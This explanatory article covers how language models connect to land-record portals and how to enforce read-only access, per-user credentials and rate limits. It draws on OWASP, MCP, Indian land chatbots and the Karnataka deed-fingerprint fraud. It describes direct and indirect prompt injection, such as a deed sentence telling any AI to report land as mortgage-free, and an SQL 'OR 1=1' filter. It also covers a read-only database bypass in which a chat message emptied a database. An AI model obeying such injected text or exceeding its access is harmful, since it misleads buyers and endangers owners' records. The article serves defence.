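# Connecting language models to government land-record portals: read-only access, per-user credentials and rate limits

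## How a language model reaches a land-record portal, and what insecure plugin design means

A land-record portal is a government website or programming interface through which people search official land records and, in some places, change them. Governments and private firms are connecting large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to these portals so that people can ask in ordinary words who owns a plot or whether a bank has a claim on it. A program between the model and the portal turns the model's output into a request. If that program passes on whatever the model generates, or has more access than a lookup needs, a mistake or a deceptive message in the chat can affect the land record. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes rankings of software weaknesses, named this problem "insecure plugin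 design" in 2023. The usual defences are limits set outside the model: read-only access, a separate credential for each user instead of a shared account, and a limit on the number of requests in a given time.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no public account of anyone breaching a land-record portal through a language model's connection to it. The direct evidence of harm comes from cases where people abused land portals that had no AI attached, and from cases where AI tools leaked or damaged data on other kinds of system. Applying either to a land portal with a model attached means arguing by analogy, and the analogy is better for some parts of the connection than for others.

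### What a land-record portal holds

The basic unit of the record is the parcel, a bounded piece of land with an identifier. In much of India the identifier is a survey number such as 112/3, which means subdivision 3 of survey plot 112. Many villages have a plot 112, so the village is also needed to identify the parcel. For each parcel, the record lists the owner or owners, any charges on it (such as a mortgage or a court's attachment order) and the transfers that led to the current ownership. Countries differ in how much of this the public may see.

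Most portals offer some mix of four actions, and the damage a mistaken request can do differs greatly among them. A search returns information without changing the record. An order for a certified copy costs money and produces a document that a bank or court may accept as evidence. One example is the Indian encumbrance certificate, an extract listing the registered transactions and charges on a property over a period. In an application, the user asks an official to decide something, such as a mutation, which in India is the change of the name in the land record after a sale, inheritance or partition. Registration enters a deed that later buyers and lenders will rely on. A program that answers questions about ownership needs only the search.

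### One question, there and back

Suppose a user types "who owns survey number 112/3?" into a chat application. The application passes this unchecked text to the model with a list of tools. A tool (commonly called a "plugin" in 2023) is a function that a program can run for a language model. The model only generates text in an agreed format, and the software around it treats that text as a request to run the function.

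A program called the connector receives the tool call, checks it and sends its own request to the portal. Developers once had to write a custom integration for every new data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* gave this as the reason for a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). AI applications ("clients" in MCP) use the protocol to find and call the tools that connectors ("servers") offer. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI agents to business tools.

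Before calling any tool, the client requests a list of tools from the connector. For each tool, the list gives a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the tool's parameters and their types, all written by the connector's developer. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the list may vary with the caller's authorization, so a citizen's application could receive only a search tool, while a registry clerk's also receives one for mutations. The developer may attach notes on how a tool behaves, for instance that it only reads. The specification requires clients to treat these notes as untrusted unless they trust the server. A note does not restrict what a tool can do, so software outside the model has to enforce read-only scope.

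The model's output for the question might look like the example below. The tool and its parameters are made up, but the layout follows the version of the standard that Model Context Protocol (2026) described on its blog in July.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_owner",
    "arguments": {
      "village_code": "600214",
      "survey_number": "112/3"
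    }
  }
}
```

The developer fixed the names of the tool and its two parameters, and the model supplied the values. The model took "112/3" from the user's question, but the user never typed "600214". The model may have derived that code from a village named earlier in the conversation, or it may have produced a plausible code that belongs to some other village.

Only the user knows which village they meant, so the application has to display the call for them to check it. MCP recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before sending them, and that a human always be able to deny a call. The application would have to show the village's name, since a bare code would not help much. The protocol also lets the connector reply that it needs more input, so the application can ask the user for the missing information instead of leaving the model to guess.

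The connector is the next component that can stop a bad request, and the first that checks requests with ordinary program code. It can confirm that the tool exists, that the village code is on the official list and that the survey number has the right form. It can also look up the caller's rights and count the caller's recent requests. The MCP specification says that servers "must" validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs, whereas it says that clients "should" carry out most of their duties. But a connector that skips all of these steps will still answer calls. SecurityWeek reports that the July 2026 revision shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

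Each request carries the name and version of the client application, but this does not identify the person typing. The connector also cannot determine from the call whether the village code came from the user, the model's guess or a document the model had read earlier.

The connector then sends its own request to the portal, using a format and credential chosen by its developer. The portal's operator can check the credential, the rights attached to it and the number of requests, but if the connector uses one account for everybody, all the requests appear to come from one very active customer. Such a connector can also become a confused deputy, security engineers' term for a program with high privileges that someone without those privileges manipulates into using them.

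The answer returns by the same route. A registry clerk entered the owner's name, probably copying it from a deed that the parties or their lawyers had drafted, so private individuals chose part of the record's text. The connector can keep only the fields needed to answer the question and check them against an output schema, which defines what a result may contain. The schema will reject a missing owner or an extra column, but it will usually accept any text in the name field. The model then turns the result into a sentence, which the user can compare with the record only if the application shows both.

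### Instructions inside the data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved record as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts the model should follow as instructions.

In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the text. For example, someone might claim to be registry staff in maintenance mode and ask the land chatbot for every parcel in a neighbour's name. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in the data the model retrieves. Suppose a seller gets a sentence into a deed's property description instructing any AI system that reads it to report the land as free of mortgages. When a buyer later asks the chatbot about charges, the model retrieves the deed, follows the instruction and gives a false answer.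 This can happen even if the connector has read-only access and the seller never uses the chatbot. Whether such a sentence would get through a registry's intake depends on how much free text the registry accepts and who reads it, and there seem to be no public cases of this in a land record.

The seriousness of prompt injection is disputed. OWASP has put it first in every edition of its list for language-model applications. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that, according to OWASP, the attack would fall outside the top ten of the 2026 edition if raw incident counts determined the ranking. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' defensive work, which leaves fewer clean exploits to report. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rarer than practitioners fear. A contributor to an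 earlier edition, writing as rharang in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, considers the indirect form more important in practice. That seems plausible for a land portal, since the record consists largely of text that interested parties helped write.

However often attacks occur, OWASP's advice to designers in 2026 is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go.

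### The 2023 entry, restated for a land lookup

OWASP's *LLM07*, the seventh entry in the 2023 list, describes plugins that the model calls automatically with "no application control over the execution". It adds that developers are likely to accept free text from the model without validation. The entry concerns plugins that an organization builds itself; OWASP put plugins from outside suppliers under a separate heading, supply chain vulnerabilities. It gives five common examples of the weakness, none of which mentions land. Each has a close equivalent in a land lookup:

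1. *All parameters in one text field.* The tool accepts "owner of 112/3 in Rampur" as a single string. The connector has to work out which part is the village, and anyone who can influence the string can append further requests to it.
2. *Configuration strings that override settings.* The tool takes the portal's web address as one of its inputs. In OWASP's own scenario, about weather forecasts, an attacker substitutes an address under his control and so feeds his own content to the model. Here the content would be a forged ownership record.
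3. *Raw SQL or program code.* SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If the tool accepts a ready-made filter, then `survey_number = '112/3' OR 1=1` will match every parcel in the table, because one always equals one.
4. *Authentication without authorization for the particular plugin.* The connector verifies that a citizen has logged in and never asks what the login covers. The citizen can then call the mutation tool meant for clerks.
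5. *Treating all model output as the user's own words.* A sentence in a retrieved deed leads the model to order a certified copy, and the connector places the order and charges the fee as though the user had asked for it.

The last example becomes more serious when the tools can do more. In one of OWASP's attack scenarios, an attacker uses indirect prompt injection against a code-management plugin to transfer ownership of a user's repositories and lock the user out. The equivalent in a land registry, transferring ownership of someone's parcel, is the outcome the registry would most want to rule out. The comparison is limited because a repository changes hands when the software executes a command, while in many registries an official still has to approve a transfer of land.

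Strict parameterized input is the most tool-specific of the seven preventions in the entry. It means using separate fields, each with a type and a permitted range. In the land lookup, the connector would accept a village code from a fixed list and a survey number written as digits, a slash, and more digits. The SQL trick above would then fail because `OR 1=1` does not match that format. Setting the format takes local knowledge, because real subdivisions often have letters or a second slash in their numbers, and too tight a rule would block genuine owners. If a tool must accept free text, OWASP recommends a second layer that parses the text into typed calls and validates them.

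OWASP also asks developers to expose as little functionality as the task allows, to use proper identities such as those OAuth2 provides (a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password), and to require the user to manually confirm any action by a sensitive plugin. The rest of its advice is general good practice in testing and web interface security. For MCP, the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, similarly advises separating write paths from read paths and enforcing scope somewhere the operator controls. Its public example is a GitHub system that runs its MCP server read-only and sends every write through a separate job with its own permissions.

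### What became of the category

Insecure Plugin Design appeared in only one edition of OWASP's list. In the 2025 list, seventh place went to System Prompt Leakage, the exposure of the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, and no entry has plugins in its title. OWASP (2024) announced that list in November 2024 with a summary of the changes. The summary covers the new entry and an expanded one on Excessive Agency, OWASP's term for a model with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, but does not mention Insecure Plugin Design. The 2023 list had Insecure Plugin Design seventh and Excessive Agency eighth, so the second is not a new name for the first.

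A comparison of the texts shows that most of the content went into OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which repeats the advice on minimal functionality, OAuth and user approval. It also describes faults that apply directly to land portals. One is a tool meant for reading that connects to a database with an account that can also update, insert and delete. Another is a tool that serves individual users through one privileged account with access to everybody's files. The entry goes further than its predecessor on one point, the principle of complete mediation: the system behind the tool, which for a land lookup is the portal, should itself check every request against policy instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed.

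The 2025 entry keeps less of the advice on the form of a call. It warns against open-ended tools and recommends sanitizing inputs, but it drops the 2023 instruction to use typed parameters with range checks. A developer who writes a land connector from the current category alone would learn a good deal about permissions but little about what `survey_number` should accept, so the 2023 text is still worth reading.

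Excessive Agency has since moved up. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with the OWASP project, places it third on the 2026 list, after prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. OWASP's September press release (OWASP, 2026) quotes a supporter, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, who also calls the risk "now number three". Bargury adds that expert judgement and recorded incidents agree most clearly on this risk, though he has an interest in the point because Zenity sells security for AI agents. In January 2025, Rharang had proposed renaming the category "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", after the old rule that a program should hold only the rights its task requires. That name has the advantage of placing the fault with the people who set the permissions.

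### Harm from users, from records and from the model

The 2025 entry applies "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", which is sensible for deciding on permissions. But the cause matters when choosing checks, because a control that stops a dishonest user can be useless against deceptive text in a deed.

A malicious user wants something the portal would refuse or would supply only slowly. Such a user could attack the portal directly, so a connector adds danger mainly when its credential gives more access than the user's own, or when it makes bulk searching easier. Identity checks help, as does non-binding advice in the MCP specification about handles, the identifiers a connector issues so that a later call can refer to an earlier one. Under this advice, a server that authenticates its callers should treat a handle as a name that grants no access, and should check the caller's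 authorization for it on every call. The same reasoning applies to the numbers a land portal issues, so knowing the number of someone's pending mutation application should not be enough to open it.

When a record contains malicious text, every identity check still passes, because the user is honest and the login is genuine. The absence of dangerous tools protects the user, as does a confirmation step that shows each action before it happens. Neither protects a buyer from a false answer about a mortgage, so the application also has to show the charges from the register itself beside the model's summary.

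The remaining source of harm is the model's own behaviour, without any attacker. A model can make mistakes, as with the guessed village code, and it can keep retrying. MCP encourages retries by design. When a tool returns an error about its input, the client should pass the error to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. This is useful when a date is in the wrong format, but after a reply of "no such parcel" it may lead a model to try 112/1, 112/2 and 112/4, and then the next village. Each request is valid, but together they become a crawl of the register that nobody intended. A rate limit is the natural control, though OWASP lists it among the measures that do not prevent excessive agency and only limit the damage until someone notices.

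Detailed error messages help a model correct its mistakes, but in one of OWASP's 2023 scenarios an attacker uses error messages for reconnaissance before breaking in. A connector can address both concerns by describing what was wrong with the input without disclosing anything about the database behind it.

The guessed village code is the harder problem. If 600214 is the code of a real village that has a plot 112/3, the call is well formed, the user is authorized to make it, and a single request doesn't exceed the rate limit. The portal then returns an accurate record for the wrong plot. If the answer names the village as well as the owner, the user at least has a chance to notice the mistake.

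## Land-record chatbots in Indian states and the meaning of read-only

Four Indian states launched chatbots for land services in 2025 and early 2026, and three of these already take applications or complaints as well as questions. A guessed village code in a search gives one person a wrong answer, but in an application for mutation it could start an official procedure over a stranger's land. None of the public descriptions names a language model. The four services therefore show directly what governments want land chatbots to do, but only by analogy what could go wrong once a model chooses the actions.

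### What the four chatbots do

Telangana added a chatbot, Bhu Mitra (roughly "friend of the land"), to its land portal, Bhu Bharati. Hyderabad News Hunt's *Telangana’s Bhu Mitra chatbot launched to clear land-related queries in four languages* (2025) reports that the Projects Lab at IIIT Hyderabad, a technology institute, built it in two months and that it answers in Telugu, English, Hindi and Urdu. The same report says the researchers collected material from revenue staff, including registration procedures, survey numbers and the list of prohibited lands, and visited pilot villages to talk to farmers. The Hans India's *AI-powered ‘Bhu Mitra’ to resolve all land-related issues* describes a chatbot that explains which documents a registration needs and gives web links for applications. It also mentions the status of pending cases, which would require access to individual records, but neither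 report mentions a login.

Haryana's chatbot has the same name with a hyphen, Bhu-Mitra, and runs on WhatsApp. When it was introduced in 2025, a state minister presented it as a way to get information about the revenue department's services, according to The Tribune. By October 2025 the news agency PTI listed complaints and demarcation (the official marking of a plot's boundaries) among its services. Hindustan Times' *Haryana launches ‘Bhu-Mitra’ WhatsApp chatbot for land, revenue services* gives a longer list, announced by the state in March 2026. The list includes copies of the jamabandi (the record of who owns and cultivates a plot), copies of mutations, compensation registration and tokens for deeds, which are presumably places in the registration queue. It also includes "deed registration" but describes this as assistance, so the chatbot probably doesn't register anything itself.

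Sumita Misra, the state's senior revenue official, calls Bhu-Mitra "smart" and "conversational" and says that citizens use it with "a few taps", which could describe either a fixed menu or a language model. Haryana's separate website for certified copies requires applicants to log in with a one-time password sent to their registered mobile number, and a revenue official verifies each application, ThePrint reports. There is no public information on how the chatbot identifies its users or whether requests for copies through WhatsApp go through the same checks.

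Chhattisgarh launched its Bhuiyan chatbot, which is also available on WhatsApp, on 9 February 2026. *Chhattisgarh Launches Bhuiyan WhatsApp Chatbot and Auto-Diversion Facility for Land Services* (Sharma, 2026) lists seven services. They include information on land and revenue courts, as well as applications for mutation, for a Kisan Credit Book (a document for farmers) and for linking an Aadhaar number (India's national identity number). Sharma does not mention a model or an identity check.

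The Centre for Modernizing Government Initiative, a state body, developed Odisha's Ama Sathi chatbot with Meta, the owner of WhatsApp. Mishra, in *Ama Sathi*, counts more than 150 services, 11 of them revenue services. Citizens can check land records and revenue details by text or voice, in Odia or English, according to OrissaPost. They can also file complaints, which go straight to the tehsildar, the revenue officer in charge of a sub-district. It is not clear from the public descriptions which model, if any, interprets the messages, or how the service identifies senders.

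The phone number attached to each WhatsApp conversation identifies an account, but the person typing may be a relative who shares the phone or an agent who handles the owner's papers. This is a greater concern for one of Chhattisgarh's services, which links mobile numbers. If the state sends one-time passwords or notices to the linked number, whoever changes the link could receive them instead of the owner.

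The table sorts the four services by what happens to the state's data. "Not reported" means only that the function does not appear in the public descriptions.

| Chatbot | General information | Reading a record | Filing a request | Changing a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhu Mitra (Telangana) | Registration steps, documents, government initiatives | Possibly, for the status of pending cases | Web links for applications | Not reported |
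| Bhu-Mitra (Haryana) | Revenue services | Copies of ownership and mutation records, complaint status | Deed tokens, demarcation, compensation, complaints | Unclear; "deed registration" probably means assistance |
| Bhuiyan (Chhattisgarh) | Land and revenue services | Possibly, for land and revenue court information | Mutation, Aadhaar linking, Kisan Credit Book | Possibly, for mobile-number linking |
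| Ama Sathi (Odisha) | Services of many departments | Land records, revenue details, complaint status | Complaints to revenue officers | Not reported |

### Where information turns into writing

The state governments' descriptions do not clearly separate reading records from requesting changes to them. The official notice in Informatics, the magazine of India's National Informatics Centre, advertises "instant responses and service-related information" but also lists an application for mutation. It calls Aadhaar linking an "application" but mobile-number linking a "facility", which may mean that the number changes without an official's decision. Odisha's policy is to expand what its chatbot does. Kalinga TV's *Odisha Upgrades ‘Ama Sathi’ WhatsApp Chatbot for Faster Revenue Services* (2026) reports that the revenue minister wants it to move beyond "a mere information portal".

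A useful test of read-only access is whether a conversation creates something that another person will act on. An answer about registration fees does not. A deed token takes a place that someone else could have had, and a complaint in Odisha obliges a revenue officer to respond. Both chatbots could be called read-only with respect to the register, since neither action changes the land record, but both actions affect other people. Before anyone can enforce read-only scope, the operator has to state which systems it covers, and for a land service these should include the queues as well as the register.

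Filing an application is usually safer than changing a record directly because an official still has to decide, but an application can sometimes be approved without a decision. On the day it launched the chatbot, Chhattisgarh opened an online facility for changing the permitted use of land. If officials do not decide an application within 15 days, the system automatically issues a certificate that treats the change as approved. The facility runs on the state's portal, and Sharma does not list it among the chatbot's services. If a chatbot did offer it, a mistaken filing could change a plot's legal status without any official having read the application.

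### The layers that can enforce it

Suppose a state connects a language model to a land-record portal through a connector that could offer two tools, `find_owner` and `file_mutation`. The operator wants the model only to look up records.

The simplest step is to leave `file_mutation` off the list of tools. The model may still generate a call to it, but a correctly written connector returns an "unknown tool" error and sends nothing to the portal. OWASP describes a common failure in which developers try out a tool, replace it with a better one and forget to remove the old one. A short list also gives no protection if a tool can do more than its name suggests. For example, a `search_records` tool that accepts any database command can write to the database. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows a connector to change its set of tools over time, so a service that a security officer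 approved as a lookup could offer filing a few months later, as Haryana's chatbot came to do.

Developers can also label their tools, though a label restricts nothing by itself. MCP's four labels indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. An application should assume that a tool without labels can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and reaches outside systems. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a flag it cannot trust. The maintainers settled on calling every label a hint, according to a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

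Read-only labels are still useful when the developer is trustworthy. An application can run searches without asking and have the user confirm only filings, so people don't get so many prompts that they stop reading them. But a false label is then worse than no label, because the application skips the confirmation step where the user might have caught the write.

Glama's *Search Price Paid Transactions by Postcode*, a page in a directory of MCP connectors, shows a "Read-only" badge for `land_title_search`, a tool for English and Welsh property data. The badge reflects one line of code, `"readOnlyHint": True`, which the author added when registering the tool. The function that fetches the data never refers to that line, so the declaration does not restrict what the function does.

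The tool does appear to only read, but that is because it sends a fixed query to HM Land Registry, the government registry for England and Wales, and the code allows only a postcode to be inserted. If a later version filed applications instead, the line would still label the tool read-only until someone edited it. Glama's review of the tool finds "no contradictions" between its description and its labels, but both come from the tool's developer, and the review doesn't establish whether either is true. The tool's name, `land_title_search`, is also misleading, since the tool returns up to ten recent sales with their prices and no title documents.

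An operator could also restrict access by request method, placing a filter between the connector and the portal that lets only GET requests through. A GET request normally retrieves something, while a POST request normally submits something, so the filter would stop most web forms. It would also stop the English tool, because the Land Registry's query service requires POST even for a search. The filter would still let through requests to any badly built portal page that changes data when someone opens its address. A list of permitted search addresses would be more precise, but someone would have to update it whenever the portal changed.

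A portal can enforce read-only access through a token's scope. If the token permits searching but not filing, the portal rejects any attempt to file an application, whichever tool the model calls. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a few low-risk read rights and requesting more when the user first attempts a privileged operation. Its list of common mistakes includes wildcard scopes that cover everything and servers that accept the scopes claimed in a token without their own authorization checks.

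However, if the connector's first request for authorization does not name a scope, the standard's default is for the application to ask for every scope that the connector publishes. The designers reason that a general-purpose application cannot judge which rights it needs, and that the user and the authorization server can decide at the consent screen. In a land service, the user may be a farmer who has never seen such a screen, so a lookup connector should publish only read scopes. Scopes also rely on the portal separating searching from filing, but many portals were designed for human visitors, and one login may allow both. And a read scope does not prevent harm from reading alone, such as the copying of fingerprints from property deeds in Karnataka.

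### A read-only mode that could write

Some connectors bypass the portal's web pages and query a database directly. Either the connector's code or the database account's permissions can then enforce the read-only rule. A flaw in a connector that Anthropic published as a reference example for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, shows why the difference matters. The connector was meant to let a model read data without changing it.

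Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains the mechanism. For each call, the connector ran the query inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL rejects every write. But the connector accepted several statements in one query, and one of them could end the transaction early. Any statements after that ran with the full rights of the database account. In the researchers' demonstration, an exploit that began with an ordinary-looking chat message emptied the database.

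The flaw was present in the first release on 19 November 2024, and a security researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog found it independently and submitted a report with a patch in April 2025. Zed Industries, a software company that maintained its own version of the connector, released a fix on the day it received the patch. Anthropic corrected the source code on 29 May and archived the project, but the installable package remained unpatched. In August 2025 that package still had about 21,000 downloads a week. Automated builds fetch packages repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of how many databases were exposed, but they do suggest that people kept using the connector after it was retired.

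Datadog's patch made the database accept only one statement per query and discarded the connection after each call. The researchers also advised connecting through an account with restricted privileges. If the account can only read, PostgreSQL refuses a write even after the protective transaction has ended. But they found that different users' calls could share a database connection, so an attacker with a restricted account could still set a one-millisecond time limit on it and make other people's queries fail. A read-only account therefore protects a land register's contents but may not keep the service available.

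Amazon Web Services (AWS) reported a related weakness in its PostgreSQL connector in September 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) attributes it to an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. An attacker without a login could place database commands in content that an authenticated user's session then submitted, and the commands could modify data despite the read-only setting. In a land service, the text of a deed could contain such commands. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described another way to bypass the connector's read-only check, which could let an attacker run operating-system commands on some database servers.

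AWS calls a database role with minimal privileges "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit on every query. It advises operators to let a lookup service read only the parts of the database it needs and never to connect it as an administrator. Checking generated queries before they run is still worthwhile, but two companies with considerable expertise got read-only enforcement in the connector wrong. Their reports concern weaknesses, not attacks on land registers, and the comparison holds only where a state lets its connector query a database. A private firm that works through a state's public portal has no control over the database role.

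A separate copy of the data protects the register better than any restricted account. The registry exports the records needed for lookups, perhaps every night, to a second database with no connection back to the register. A successful attack can damage the copy but not the official record, and heavy searching won't slow the clerks' system. Telangana's chatbot may already work much like this, if it draws only on the material the researchers collected from revenue staff.

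A copy of the register omits anything registered since the last export. If a mortgage is registered in the morning, a buyer who asks that afternoon, before the next export, will be falsely reassured, so each answer should carry the date of the copy. The registry also has a second store of personal data to protect. Someone who alters the copy can deceive everyone who consults it until the next export, which for a buyer about to pay is nearly as bad as an alteration to the register.

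### The case for letting a chatbot file

Strict enforcement burdens the people these chatbots are meant to help. During the Bhu Bharati pilot, Telangana's officials found that users struggled to get their questions answered. According to The Hans India, agents at registration and revenue offices charged farmers heavily for information even about minor matters. Misra argues that with Haryana's service, citizens no longer have to visit offices or "navigate complex portals". The Sunday Guardian's (2025) report on the launch of Ama Sathi quoted Odisha's chief secretary, Manoj Ahuja, calling access to public services "fragmented and cumbersome".

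These are officials promoting their own projects, and the reports do not measure how many chatbot users could not have used a portal. Their argument is still good. A farmer who can ask about a mutation by voice but cannot apply for one will probably pay an agent to apply. That agent may hold the farmer's documents and phone, and may make mistakes or cheat. A chatbot that files applications should therefore often be compared with this agent rather than with a careful citizen at a computer.

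The usual solution is to put filing in a separate tool and have the user confirm each action outside the chat. The operator can then give the filing tool its own permissions and switch it off without losing the lookups. Confirmation must happen outside the chat because injected text may cause the model to describe an action wrongly or treat an unrelated "yes" as consent.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) provides a mechanism for this called URL mode, in which the connector sends the user to a web page for a sensitive step. The designers had passwords, payments and authorizations chiefly in mind. For an application for mutation, it could work as follows:

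1. The model calls the filing tool with the parcel and the names. The connector saves a draft and files nothing.
2. The connector replies that it needs the user's input and supplies the address of a page on the government portal.
3. The chat application displays the page's domain and opens it only if the user agrees.
4. The user logs in to the page, which shows the draft beside the village name and the current owner from the register. The user then submits or rejects it.
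5. The application repeats the original call, and the connector checks its own records to see whether the user submitted the draft.

Agreeing to open the page doesn't complete the action, so an application that wrongly reports the user's consent cannot file anything. The standard forbids the connector to send a link that already grants access to a protected resource, because a malicious application could use it to impersonate the user. The connector must also tie the request to the user's identity. Otherwise, an attacker could prepare a transfer in one chat and send the link to the landowner, who might approve it as routine paperwork.

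None of the four states has publicly described using MCP, but the arrangement does not depend on it. Telangana's web links are a basic version, in which the chatbot explains and the citizen applies on the portal. Haryana could add a link from WhatsApp to its existing one-time-password login, but it should keep its alerts in a separate channel. In March 2026 Misra announced that text messages about deed registration would also come through Bhu-Mitra. If they stop arriving as ordinary texts, an owner would learn of a false filing only through the service that had accepted it.

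Confirming on a web page sends people back to the kind of site they could not use. However, a page that shows one parcel in the user's language, with one button to approve and one to refuse, is much easier to use than a full portal. Some people will still need a relative or an agent to read it to them, and an automated phone call or a visit to a service centre may suit them better. The form of confirmation can also depend on the action. A reply in the chat may be enough to confirm a complaint, since a mistaken one only wastes an officer's time, but an application for mutation can put someone's ownership in question and justifies the extra step.

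## Fingerprints copied from Karnataka's property deeds: harm from reading alone

In 2023, landowners in Karnataka, a state in southern India, lost money to criminals who misused their property deeds. Police said the criminals downloaded registered deeds from the state's registration portal, Kaveri 2.0, copied the fingerprints and Aadhaar numbers in them, and used these to empty the owners' bank accounts. Nobody altered the register, so a read-only connector would not have protected the owners. AI played no part, but a language-model tool that fetched the same deeds would expose the same fingerprints.

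### From a deed to a bank account

Section 32A of the Registration Act requires Indian property deeds to carry the fingerprints of every buyer and seller. Many deeds also showed the parties' Aadhaar numbers. The Ministry of Finance describes the Aadhaar-enabled Payment System (AePS) as a bank-led system that authenticates customers by their Aadhaar biometrics, mostly fingerprints. A customer can withdraw cash at an agent's terminal by giving their Aadhaar number and pressing a finger on a reader. A deed with both the number and the fingerprints therefore contained nearly everything a thief needed to withdraw money from a party's account.

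South First's *Bengaluru cops clamp down on cybercrime using biometrics from land records* (2024) reports that agents registered on the portal downloaded deeds and sold each set of fingerprints and numbers for at least ₹5,000, about 60 US dollars. The buyers moulded the prints in silicone rubber and used them to withdraw money through payment terminals in other states. They made repeated withdrawals because each was limited to ₹10,000, with a daily limit of ₹25,000. One Bengaluru shopkeeper, who had registered land in May 2023, lost ₹43,800 in five withdrawals between 7 and 25 October, according to South First's *‘Aadhaar-enabled’ cheating* (2023). He told police he had shared no one-time password. The Hindu's *Mangaluru court grants bail to Aadhaar Enabled Payment System fraud case accused* describes a quicker theft in that coastal city, where a couple registered a property on 1 September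 and lost ₹100,000 between 11 and 16 September.

Bengaluru's police had registered 116 AePS cases by early November 2023 and 128 by January 2024. These totals cover all fraud through the payment system, so some of the fingerprints may not have come from property deeds. South First reports seven arrests, which solved six cases, but it may have counted two men twice, because two of the five it lists as later arrests have almost the same names as the first two. In Mangaluru, police arrested three men over ten cases. Deccan Herald reports that the police found more than 1,000 registration documents from Karnataka and over 300 from Andhra Pradesh and other states. There seem to be no public reports of convictions, so the method described here is the police's account.

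The police have also given different accounts of how the gangs got the deeds. Mangaluru's police commissioner said the mastermind had hacked into Kaveri 2.0, according to Udayavani's *Cybertheft using stolen biometric data*. Deccan Herald's *Rise in Aadhaar biometric fraud keeps cops on their toes* (2023), on the Bengaluru arrests, describes the papers as publicly available. If the gangs simply downloaded them, the portal was working as designed. Requiring an account did not help much, because every account could apparently open other people's deeds.

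### A warning ten months earlier

Officials had known of the danger. In June 2022 police near Hyderabad arrested seven people who had allegedly copied fingerprints from deeds on Andhra Pradesh's portal. Telangana Today's *Cyberabad cops nab gang cloning fingerprints to steal cash* (2022) reports 10,000 cloned fingerprints and about ₹1.5 million stolen from 149 people. At a meeting that December, Saurabh Garg, the head of UIDAI, the agency that runs Aadhaar, told state officials that someone could print a deed from a government website and make a silicone copy of the fingerprint on it. The Department of Land Resources' *Minutes of the Bhumi Samvaad-III* (2023) show that Karnataka's commissioner for land survey also spoke at the meeting. Garg wanted the states to hide the first eight of the twelve Aadhaar digits and to stop putting fingerprints on deeds. A senior official answered that the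 law required all ten prints.

In July 2023, the Government of Haryana's *Masking (Covering) with a paper slip of appropriate size the finger prints* (2023) ordered registration officers to cover the fingerprints and any Aadhaar number with paper slips before scanning a deed. This kept the prints and number out of the scan, while the paper original still satisfied the law.

After the thefts, Karnataka's revenue department removed the biometric pages from the portal and hid the Aadhaar numbers at the police's request. A deputy police commissioner, B S Laxmi Prasad, told South First in January 2024 that new cases had since fallen significantly, though the arrests may have contributed. People cannot replace their fingerprints as they can a stolen bank card, and she warned that criminals could still use deeds they had downloaded earlier.

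Much of the blame reasonably belongs to the payment system. Garg had told the same meeting that UIDAI's check for live fingers could already detect silicone, but Biometric Update's *Missing fingerprint liveness detection opens the door for Aadhaar spoofing attacks*, citing The Hindu, traces the frauds to payments made without such a check. Stricter payment rules also protect people whose prints are already in circulation, which no change to a land portal can do. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud* (2024) lists several such rules, including a ₹50,000 monthly cap on withdrawals and an option for customers to switch AePS off. By then citizens had reported around 29,000 AePS frauds nationwide, and the government kept no separate count of those involving cloned prints. But a registry does not control the banks, and it cannot predict which other systems will later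 accept something it has published.

### Returning fields instead of documents

A connector with a `get_deed` tool that returns the scanned document would repeat Karnataka's mistake. It lacks field scope, a limit on which parts of a record a tool returns and which keys it can search by.

The safest form is a fixed list of fields: the connector takes the owner's name, the charges and a few others from the registry's database and discards the rest. If the registry later adds a column for caste or telephone numbers, the connector doesn't return it until a developer adds it to the list. Returning everything except known identifiers fails whenever an identifier turns up in an unexpected place.

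In a scanned deed, an Aadhaar number may be in the opening paragraph, on an attached photocopy or in a handwritten note. In *KAVERI 2.0*, Prabhakara and Madhusudhana (2024), two officials of Karnataka's registration department, answered "No" in September 2024 to the question of whether an AI tool was available for masking Aadhaar numbers, tax numbers and fingerprints on PDF deeds. According to The Hindu, the state's revenue minister had told reporters a month earlier that only the last four digits would be visible and that fingerprints would be masked, so the department presumably had some other method. Digital masking can also fail invisibly. If someone draws a black box over a number in a PDF, the text may remain in the file underneath, and a connector that extracts text will read it.

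The point at which a state masks its deeds determines what a connector can leak. Haryana's slips hide the number before a deed is scanned, so no program has to find it later, but they don't protect deeds scanned earlier. According to Punekar News' *Property Deed Privacy Boost*, Maharashtra's registration department planned a computer system to keep Aadhaar numbers and thumbprints confidential in publicly downloaded copies. Such a system could also cover old deeds, but if the stored scans remain unmasked, a connector with access to the internal archive would bypass the protection. MediaNama (2023) reported that the Kolkata police asked for masking on West Bengal's website too.

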